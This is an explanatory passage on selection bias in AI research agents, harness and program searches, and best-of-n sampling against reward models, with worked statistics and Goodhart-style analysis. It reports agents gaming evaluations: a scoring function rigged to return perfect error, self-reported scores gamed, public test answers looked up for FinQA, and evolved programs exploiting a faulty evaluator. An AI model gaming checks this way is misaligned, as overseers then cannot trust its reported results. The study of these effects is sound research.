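Agents that write machine-learning code choose among their own programs much as a prompt loop chooses among prompts. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on 22 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. The contests belong to MLE-bench, a benchmark that awards medals based on where a submission would have placed among the human entrants. Each agent had 24 hours to write, debug and improve training programs. It scored each program by cross-validation, splitting the labelled data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other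 four. It then submitted the program with the highest validation score.

The agents often produced a program that would have won a medal but submitted a different one. Choosing the final program by its score on the contest's test data would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. Using the test score to guide the whole search as well would have raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points. The better final choice accounted for all of this gain for two of the four agents and more than 60% of it for the other two.

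The 9 to 13 points measure how much is lost by choosing the wrong program, not how much the winning score is inflated. They also exaggerate what a better selection rule could achieve, because the imagined chooser sees the test scores that decide the medals and so benefits from luck on the test data. If three equally good programs each had an independent 40% chance of a medal, someone who could see the test results would win one 78% of the time, though no rule could have told the three apart beforehand. Toledo and colleagues suggest submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best, which recovered about 10 points, but the same objection applies.

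In 90-hour runs, validation scores kept rising while test results stalled or fell, which Toledo and colleagues called overfitting. One agent's medal rate reached about 53% and then declined, and another's began to decline after about 50 hours.

### AIRA2 and the case for noise

Several members of the same team later blamed noise instead. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) set aside 10% of each contest's labelled data as a selection set and another 10% for the final choice. They used the same split for every program and hid the labels of both parts from the agents. A separate process scored the programs and reported only the selection-set scores to the agents.

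The test covered 30 contests with three runs each and measured percentile rank, the share of human entrants that a submission would have beaten. In the results table from Hambardzumyan and colleagues, the average rank with the fixed and hidden evaluation rose from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72 hours, compared with 56.8 and 56.3 without it. These averages imply that the evaluation added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, slightly more than the 13.0 and 18.4 that Hambardzumyan and colleagues report.

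A fixed split helps partly because an unusually easy set of items then raises every program's score and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then made the final choice from the same search twice, once by scores on the selection set and once by scores on the set the search had never used. The results differed only marginally, and test performance kept rising with both sets. They conclude that the decline in earlier work came from evaluation noise, not from memorized data.

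The 13-point and 18-point gains cannot establish this, because the two versions of the agent differed in more than noise. In the comparison version, the agents wrote their own validation code, chose their own splits and reported their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues name gaming of self-reported scores and faulty code as causes of the gap. In one contest, an agent's program stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, for any predictions. Rerunning the program would give the same result, so its score was neither lucky nor memorized. Two more versions of the agent would have separated the causes, one with fixed splits but self-reported scores and the other with outside scoring but changing splits.

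Comparing the two ways of choosing gives better evidence, because the programs and the scoring stay the same. If some of the leading programs were overfitted to the selection set, choosing on the unused set should have favored the more general ones. The comparison would miss any overfitting that all the leading programs shared, because both sets would then rank them alike. It could also miss a small effect, because the unused set is no larger than the selection set and its scores are noisy too.

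A version of the agent that started every program from scratch, and chose the best one on the unused set, reached a rank of 65.2 at 72 hours. That is almost 11 points below the version that kept revising programs with high selection scores, so the revisions produced real progress. Agents that see only scores from a fixed, hidden set seem to memorize little of it in 72 hours. The earlier agents wrote programs that could read the labels used to score them, so it remains unknown how much of the earlier decline came from luck, bugs or memorization.

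The same system did memorize answers when it could find them. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, it beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit cleared only six of these. For FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the public dataset and built a table that matched test questions to their answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78, because holding out a test set does not prevent memorization when the answers are public.

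### Memorization needs information

A program can memorize test items only if information about them reaches the search. Listing the right answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions takes up to 5,000 bits, and a search that receives far fewer bits of feedback cannot reconstruct the list. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) used this idea to limit and measure overfitting.

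Suppose the final model depends on the selection set only through a message from a list of M possible messages, and someone fixed the list before seeing the selection set. At most M models can then result. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that its score on n items is off by more than ε at no more than 2exp(−2nε²). Adding up this chance over all M models and setting the total to δ gives

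ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no model on the list has a score that is off by more than ε. This guarantee covers whichever model the search selects, and it limits how much either luck or memorization can distort that model's score. Apart from the small contribution of δ, the bound equals √(2 ln M) standard errors at 50% accuracy, the usual approximation for the best of M candidates. The bound is calculated as if the search had tried every model that a message could describe.

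Accuracy on 5,000 items can take 5,001 values, so a search that receives exact scores could get any of 5,001^49 sequences of replies before it submits its 50th model. With δ at 5%, the bound for that model is about 20 percentage points, which is almost useless.

Bertran and colleagues therefore reduced each reply to one bit, which shows only whether the new model beats the best so far. They call this a ladder mechanism, after a 2015 scheme by Blum and Hardt that released rounded scores. They allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh, one for each way to choose the other six improvements from the remaining 49 submissions. For 5,000 items, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, and it holds for all seven at once with 95% confidence.

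A sharper version for right-or-wrong scores gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on five classification tasks. The actual differences between selection and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

Agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat agents that saw full scores on eight datasets, which covered tables, images, text, image generation and models of human preferences. Most of the useful feedback seems to be coarse, because the agents choose among approaches that differ widely in performance.

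### Describing a winning program in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also compressed the result of a search instead of its feedback. An agent based on Claude Opus spent up to several hundred iterations improving a training program, seeing only scores. A second agent read the record of the search and condensed the winning approach into 32 tokens, roughly 20 words of shorthand. A third agent wrote its own program using this message and the training data, without seeing any selection items or any of the original code.

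The searches reached 41 successive best models, and for 38 of them the third agent came within 5% of the original selection score or beat it. The message for a language model with about 30 settings changed from their defaults still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8. With an empty message, the third agent only matched the first iteration of the search, so the improvement depended on the messages.

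This is strong evidence against heavy memorization but little evidence against small inflation. At 94% accuracy, a tolerance of 5% is 4.7 points, far more than luck could plausibly add with 5,000 items. The third agent's model was also evaluated on the same selection items as the original, so an approach that happened to suit those items would pass the test.

The formal guarantee for a 32-token message is also weak. It covers only the reproduced model, not the original. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, even though the messages are written in a narrow technical shorthand.

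To check that the method could detect memorization, the researchers ran agents under conditions that encouraged it. They told the agents to maximize validation accuracy by any means and gave them direct access to the selection items. On several tasks, they also used a smaller selection set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the selection result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because agents had trained on the selection items. Messages of 128 tokens failed to reproduce the selection result at each of these 38 checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64.

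The agents behind the figure of 38 in 102 were told to aim for the highest score and could also read the test items, so the figure does not measure the effect of that instruction alone. The agents in the main experiment could not read the test items and showed no overfitting on any dataset.

### Benchmark reuse and the size of the test

The concern that reusing a test makes its scores less reliable is older than research agents. Machine-learning researchers have tuned their models against the same public benchmarks for years, and two studies from 2019 looked for evidence of this problem. According to Bertran and colleagues, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100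 Kaggle competitions, comparing the public rankings, which entrants could consult while they worked, with final rankings on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The number of selection items accounts for most of the difference between these findings and the results of Hu and Tang's prompt loops, which used 16 items and had final scores 13 to 20 points too high. The next table gives the expected inflation for the best of 50 equally good candidates with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors.

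| Selection items | Standard error | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.5 points | 25.8 points |
| 256 | 2.9 points | 6.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

Real candidates differ in quality and share many errors, so their inflation is usually smaller. In the main experiments by Bertran and colleagues, where agents saw only scores or one-bit replies, the smallest selection sets had 5,000 items, which keeps the standard error of an accuracy below 0.71 percentage points. At that size, even a long search can gain little from luck, and serious overfitting requires memorization. A loop that selects on 50 items can badly overstate its result without memorizing anything, so low inflation on large benchmarks is no reason to trust the winning score from a small one.

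### Searching for a better harness

Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether a search has overfitted. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined searches that rewrite an agent's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

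When the search used all 89 tasks both to improve the harness and to report the result, the selected harness solved 69.7% of tasks in one attempt, averaged over three models, compared with 67.6% for the starting harness. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the search solved 79.0%, but five independent attempts with the starting harness solved 82.0%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from trying each task several times.

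Wang and colleagues then ran the search on 45 tasks, chose a harness on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4, so the average change was about zero. They took this as a sign of severe overfitting.

The numbers are too small to support that reading. With two runs per task, each model had 68 attempts, so a change of 1.2 or 1.4 points is about one solved attempt. The gain on the tasks used for the search was only 2.1 points, so there is little contrast to explain. A score on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points, so the choice among harnesses was close to random. The results show that the search did not produce a large general improvement, but they cannot distinguish a memorized gain from a small real gain or from no gain.

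Harness revision clearly helped in long games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to discover each game's rules by playing. Letting it revise its whole harness during play raised the average score on the 25 public games from 43.3 to 77.5 for one model and from 21.1 to 38.2 for another. Each harness only had to work on the game it was written for, so the search was meant to fit it closely to that game.

### Choosing among whole runs

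If a researcher repeats a search from scratch, reporting the best run adds another round of selection. Each run starts from its own random seed, and two runs of the same method can end with very different programs.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-search methods on five tasks, with 40 seeds per method and 200 iterations per run. From the logs, they calculated the average best score for any number of runs stopped at any iteration. The table shows these scores in thousandths for Cloudcast, a task about reducing the cost of sending data between cloud regions. Higher scores are better.

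| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX is the worst method for someone who runs a search once, but the best for someone who can run it 40 times. Cloudcast's evaluator is deterministic, so 1.82 is an accurate score for the best program on the tested workloads. It would be misleading to use that score to predict the result of a single EvoX run, or to compare EvoX with a rival that ran only once.

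The order at 40 runs is uncertain too. Oved and colleagues had exactly 40 runs of each method, so each figure in the last column is the score of a single program, and the order might change with another 40 runs of each.

The best way to divide a fixed budget into runs also varied. On a task about scheduling language models on servers, given a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations each.

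More runs also made it more likely that at least one would exploit a fault in the evaluator. In a task that required ordering 100 database transactions, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced programs that exploited the evaluator's acceptance of a schedule with only one transaction. The better of the two scored 21,277, while the other two methods reached at most 4,973. A run drawn at random from the 40 has a 5% chance of using the trick, and a set of ten has a 44% chance of including a run that does. These two runs probably also explain why AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766. If both scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below either rival's average.

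A smaller study shows how far single evaluations can mislead a search. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) used small language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters in pipelines that write a program, run it and try to repair its errors. An evolutionary search chose the models, prompts and number of repair steps, and scored each pipeline once on 25 problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. The winning pipelines of two searches solved 84% and 88% of their 25 problems. On all 164 problems, averaged over five runs, they solved 59.9% and 57.2%.

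At 60% accuracy, a score on 25 problems has a standard error of 9.8 points. The first winner's excess of 24 points is about 2.5 standard errors, as expected for the best of 100 equally good pipelines. The second search did not balance its batches of problems by difficulty, so an easy batch may account for part of its larger gap.

McAndrews also reports that scores on the full set fell by 5 to 7% when an average of five runs replaced a single run. These are relative changes, equal to 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy:

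| Pipeline | Problems solved in a single run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no repair | 82 | 76.6 |
| One model writes and repairs | 99 | 94.0 |
| Two models, one writes and one repairs | 101 | 93.6 |
| Winner of the search | 106 | 98.2 |

McAndrews attributes the drop to luck in single evaluations, but selection by the search can explain it only for the last pipeline, because the other three were set up by hand and one of those had no repair step. All four single runs scored 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above their five-run averages, which is unlikely for runs that nobody selected. Either someone had already picked the better runs, or something else changed between the two measurements.

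For future searches, McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per pipeline or switching off random sampling. Neither would remove the luck in the choice of 25 problems.

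## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model

Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of selection to the outputs of a language model. For each request, the model generates n outputs (16, for example), a reward model scores them, and the system shows the user only the one with the highest score.

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of text. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and marks the better one. Training adjusts the model until the preferred output tends to get the higher number. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, people must check carefully to judge whether an answer is helpful or accurate, so developers optimize the reward model's prediction instead.

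The method is simple but competitive. In WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 4 answers significantly increased how often people preferred the system's answers. Choosing the best of 64 outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the system visited many more websites over 64 attempts.

### Outputs as candidates

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the score that stands for true quality is the gold reward. The parts of best-of-n match those of a prompt search:

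| Prompt search | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|
| Candidate prompt | One of the n outputs for a request |
| Selection set and marking rule | Reward model |
| Score on the selection set | Proxy reward |
| True performance | Gold reward |
| Error from having few test items | Error from an imperfect reward model |
| Winner's inflation | Proxy gain minus gold gain |

Hu and Tang call the overoptimization of reward models the counterpart of the selection bias in their loops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same connection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they describe overfitting as a special case in which the measure is the score on a finite set of samples.

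Best-of-n sampling picks a new winner for every request, while a prompt search usually ends with one winner, whose score reflects a single draw of luck. With best-of-n, an experimenter can therefore average the inflation over many requests and measure it precisely.

The errors also differ in that randomly chosen test questions give every prompt an unbiased score before selection, while a reward model can have a consistent bias. If it has learned to score long answers too high, it will do so every time, and scoring them again will not reveal the mistake. Reducing this error requires a better reward model, which usually means one trained on more comparisons or with more parameters.

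### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence rather than by n. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes output y in a single attempt, and q(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it. The divergence, in nats, is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the outputs that best-of-n returns. It is zero when n = 1 and grows as best-of-n returns more outputs that the model rarely writes.

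The calculation is easiest with percentiles. Give each output a percentile v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that have a lower reward. If no two outputs share a reward and the rewards vary continuously, the percentile of a single output is uniform, with density 1. All n percentiles fall below v with probability vⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density nvⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

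KL = ∫ nvⁿ⁻¹ ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n + (n − 1)E[ln v],

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and E[ln v] is the average for the winner. That average is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

A system that always returned an output from the top 1/n of the distribution would have a divergence of exactly ln n. For large n, the divergence of best-of-n is nearly one nat lower, because its winner comes from the top 1/n only about 63% of the time.

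Many papers treated the formula as exact for language models, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. An output that the model writes with noticeable probability covers a range of percentiles, and treating that range as one output reduces the difference between the best-of-n distribution and the model's original distribution.

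The paper's simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 10, the true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693), while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact. There must be infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own reward, and the distribution of rewards must be continuous and strictly increasing. Text of limited length cannot meet the first condition, but long answers come close. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = one in a billion, the error is at most about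 0.002 nats. The formula is much less accurate for a request such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps writing the same few answers.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best of n outputs beats a single new output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% at n = 16. This is because n + 1 independent outputs are equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n. This win rate counts wins by the reward used for selection, so a high value is weak evidence of high gold reward.

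### Why the proxy gain is nearly a straight line

If proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winner's average proxy gain over a single output is σκₙ, which is roughly σ√(2 ln n). The divergence also grows with ln n. The proxy gain is therefore nearly proportional to the square root of the divergence, which Gao and colleagues call d:

| Outputs (n) | KL (nats) | d = √KL | Proxy gain (in units of σ) | Proxy gain divided by d |
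|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 |

The ratio in the last column rises by only 5% while n grows 15,000-fold. The proxy gain is almost linear in d, though it flattens quickly as n grows.

Mroueh proves that if the rewards of the original model's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no method, including reinforcement learning and best-of-n, can raise the average reward by more than √2 × σd. In the table, best-of-n reaches 91 to 96% of this limit.

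The inflation in a prompt search has a similar limit. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) consider an analyst who calculates many estimates from one dataset and reports one of them. If each estimate has noise with standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than normal, the average error of the reported estimate is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the estimates and the choice. This measures how much the choice depends on the noise in the estimates.

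If the analyst picks the highest-scoring of m equally good candidates with independent errors, I is ln m and the limit on the bias is σ√(2 ln m). If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, or makes it on separate data, both I and the bias are zero. If the analyst picks at random among the top m₀ candidates, the limit is σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)). Picking at random from the top 10 of 1,000 prompts, instead of taking the top scorer, lowers the limit from 3.7 standard errors to 3.0.

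Russo and Zou's limit applies to the error in a score, while Mroueh's applies to the whole proxy gain, which includes some real improvement. Both limits grow with the square root of a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the scores.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring how gold reward changes under selection would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They defined its score as the gold reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher score as better.

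They then trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The proxies had from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out smaller models, which did little better than chance. In most runs, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the outputs. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward so that a single output scored zero on average. They also scaled the gold reward to a variance of one, so a gold gain of 1 means one standard deviation of gold reward.

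One large pool of outputs per request is enough to estimate the results for many values of n. For each output in the pool, the researchers calculated the chance that it would have the highest proxy reward in a random subset of n, and used those chances to weight the gold rewards. The estimates are least precise when n is close to the size of the pool, because only a few outputs can then have the highest proxy reward in a subset.

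Gold reward first rose with n and then fell. From data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, Gao and colleagues chose the form

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gold gain and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data that the researchers had already seen.

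The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). One chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 outputs. The gain is 0.90 at n = 16, 0.95 at n = 1,000, and 0.66 at n = 60,000. It would fall to zero at d = 4, which takes 24 million outputs. With values like these, an engineer who raises n too far mostly wastes computing time, and the answers remain better than single outputs.

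α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher predicted peak. More comparisons also raised gold scores, but α and β followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped considerably.

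Using a larger language model to write the outputs did not make the problem worse. The larger model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also optimized the proxies by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of choosing among its outputs. Gold reward again rose and then fell, but the formula that fit best was d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence for the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall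 in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated d from the formula, so the horizontal axis of their charts is n on a different scale. Any error in the formula affects what d means for a given request, but not the finding that gold reward peaks at a certain n.

The curve shows averages over many requests, and the results for a single request are far less regular. One request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the output that scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the top-scoring output was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

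The gold model thus scored the pothole above the riddle's usual answer, a sponge. Gold reward is the truth in this experiment only by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out a further source of overoptimization, the gap between a reward model and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the proxies share some of the gold model's mistakes, the experiment understates how far a proxy departs from human judgement.

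### Independent error lowers the slope but not the curve

Applied to this experiment, the normal model of a prompt search treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus independent normal error. The gold gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by the shrinkage factor r, a relation that Gao and colleagues also prove in an appendix. The model therefore predicts that the gap between proxy and gold reward widens as n increases, but that gold reward never falls.

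The next table compares this prediction with the invented curve above, where α is 1 and β is 0.25. In the normal model, gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and its correlation with the proxy is 0.75, so r is 0.56.

| Outputs (n) | Proxy gain | Gold gain with independent normal error | Gold gain with α = 1, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.37 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 4.32 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
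| 60,000 | 5.70 | 3.20 | 0.66 |

In the third column, multiplying the proxy gain by 0.56 corrects it at any n, and the best choice is still the largest n the budget allows. In the last column, no single factor corrects the gain at every n, and going from 1,000 outputs to 60,000 makes the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the effect of independent error, which is the ordinary winner's curse. They attribute the β term, which independent error alone does not explain, mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its score is a poorer guide to gold reward.

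This division is an interpretation of a fitted curve, not a measurement of two separate effects. It assumes that the proxy gain is linear in d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly. They curved slightly downwards, while normally distributed scores would curve slightly upwards, as the last column of the earlier table shows. The upper tail of the proxy scores may therefore be thinner than that of a normal distribution. This would slow the growth of the gold gain even with independent error, but it could not explain a fall in the gold gain.

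The fall has other possible explanations. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that accuracy can rise and then fall if the rewards for wrong answers are lower on average than those for right answers but vary more.

The normal model is a better fit for searches that score candidates on randomly sampled test items, because the items stay as representative when the search finds better candidates. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' research agents selected programs on a fixed, hidden set and were still improving on test data after 72 hours. When a reward model or judge model scores the candidates in a prompt search, its errors may instead resemble those in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

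### Preference data and the 2026 scaling law

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gold gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer in September 2026. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the gold gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Their theory starts from a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each request makes a random share p of these responses suitable as answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method of using the comparisons can achieve an average gold gain above

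σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The limit on K is the same as Mroueh's. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit a given request. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The best possible result is therefore the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

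In a prompt search, each additional test question makes every candidate's score more accurate. In this theory, additional comparisons instead increase the number of responses the reward model has any information about, so M acts more like the number of candidates. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable design achieves the same kind of growth. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full order when the labels are exact. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The design scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, much like the posterior mean in a prompt search. On average, the chosen response's gold reward equals its proxy reward, so stronger selection never lowers gold reward. The theory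 therefore explains why the gain levels off, but it doesn't explain why the gain falls.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 requests, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 other requests with 8,192 responses each. The largest n was therefore 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gain in gold score at any n, then fitted curves to these peaks.

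For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held for the larger proxies, where √(ln M) explained 97.0 to 98.9% with exact labels, and when random noise reversed a third of the labels, where it explained 94.7 to 96.3%. Replacing best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives every response a probability that rises with its proxy reward, made little difference. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a soft form of best-of-n based on similar weights.

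The experiments show clearly that the peak grows far more slowly than √M. The evidence that it grows as √(ln M) rather than ln M is weaker. Over the range tested, these two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when matched at both ends. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish the two forms for the smallest. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

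The larger training sets also covered more requests. Every request supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered 2 requests and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of requests rather than the number of comparisons. Each peak is also the highest of several noisy averages measured on the same 128 requests, so it is subject to a small winner's curse.

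Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL limit grow in line with ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, the theoretical limits on K and M meet at 13.3 nats (about 1.6 million outputs) if p is 1, but at 6.4 nats (about 1,600 outputs) if p is 0.001. They do not estimate p in their experiments, so a developer would still have to find a suitable n by measuring gold reward.

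## When stronger selection lowers true quality

In the normal model of a prompt search, choosing from more candidates never lowers the winner's expected true performance. In best-of-n sampling, it can. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, rose with n and then fell. Whether stronger selection helps or harms depends on what kind of errors the evaluator makes and which candidates they favor.

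### Random and repeatable error

A score has three parts:

score = true quality + repeatable error + random error.

Random error, such as that from the chance selection of questions, changes when the evaluator scores the same candidate on fresh items. Repeatable error, such as a reward model's bias towards long answers, recurs every time the evaluator scores the same output.

Testing prompts on more questions reduces only random error. Suppose the true quality of the prompts in a pool has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a judge model adds a repeatable error that is independent of true quality and has the same standard deviation. Even with unlimited questions, the shrinkage factor r cannot rise above 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and the top-scoring prompt of 1,000 would still score 4.6 points too high on average.

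*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which optimizing a measure can break the relationship between that measure and the goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, which produces the ordinary winner's curse. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates with extreme scores, where the relationship between measure and goal seen among ordinary candidates no longer holds.

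Extremal Goodhart can arise because the measure is a simplification that works only over the range it was fitted to, or because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, a fault that readings from ordinary days would not reveal.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It recommends Bayesian estimation against regressional Goodhart, and shrinking scores towards the mean is one form of this. Shrinkage does not protect against extremal Goodhart if the shrinkage factor is estimated from ordinary candidates.

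Repeatable error can produce either variant. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Selection then favours longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues, who give this example, call it causal Goodhart and expect it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. True quality falls only if selection increasingly favours worse outputs.

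### One bad output in a thousand

A model with no random noise shows how this can happen. One output in 1,000 fools the evaluator into giving it the top score, and its true quality is −3. The other outputs have standard normal quality, and the evaluator scores them correctly. Best-of-n returns a bad output whenever the sample contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the truly best output, whose expected quality is κₙ. The expected true quality is therefore

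0.999ⁿκₙ − 3(1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The last column of the table changes one assumption by making the outputs that fool the evaluator as good as the others on average, so the error is independent of quality.

| Outputs (n) | Chance of a fooling output | Expected quality if fooling outputs are bad | Expected quality if they are average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 | 1.2 |
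| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.0 | 0.0 |

When the outputs that fool the evaluator are bad, the winner's expected quality peaks at about 2.0, with about 70 outputs to choose from. Beyond roughly 700 outputs, the winner is worse on average than an output picked at random. The evaluator is still right on 999 of every 1,000 outputs, and the winner's score never falls as the number of outputs grows.

If the outputs that fool the scorer have average true quality, then as selection gets stronger, expected true quality eventually falls back to that of a single output, but not below it.

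### Tails of the error

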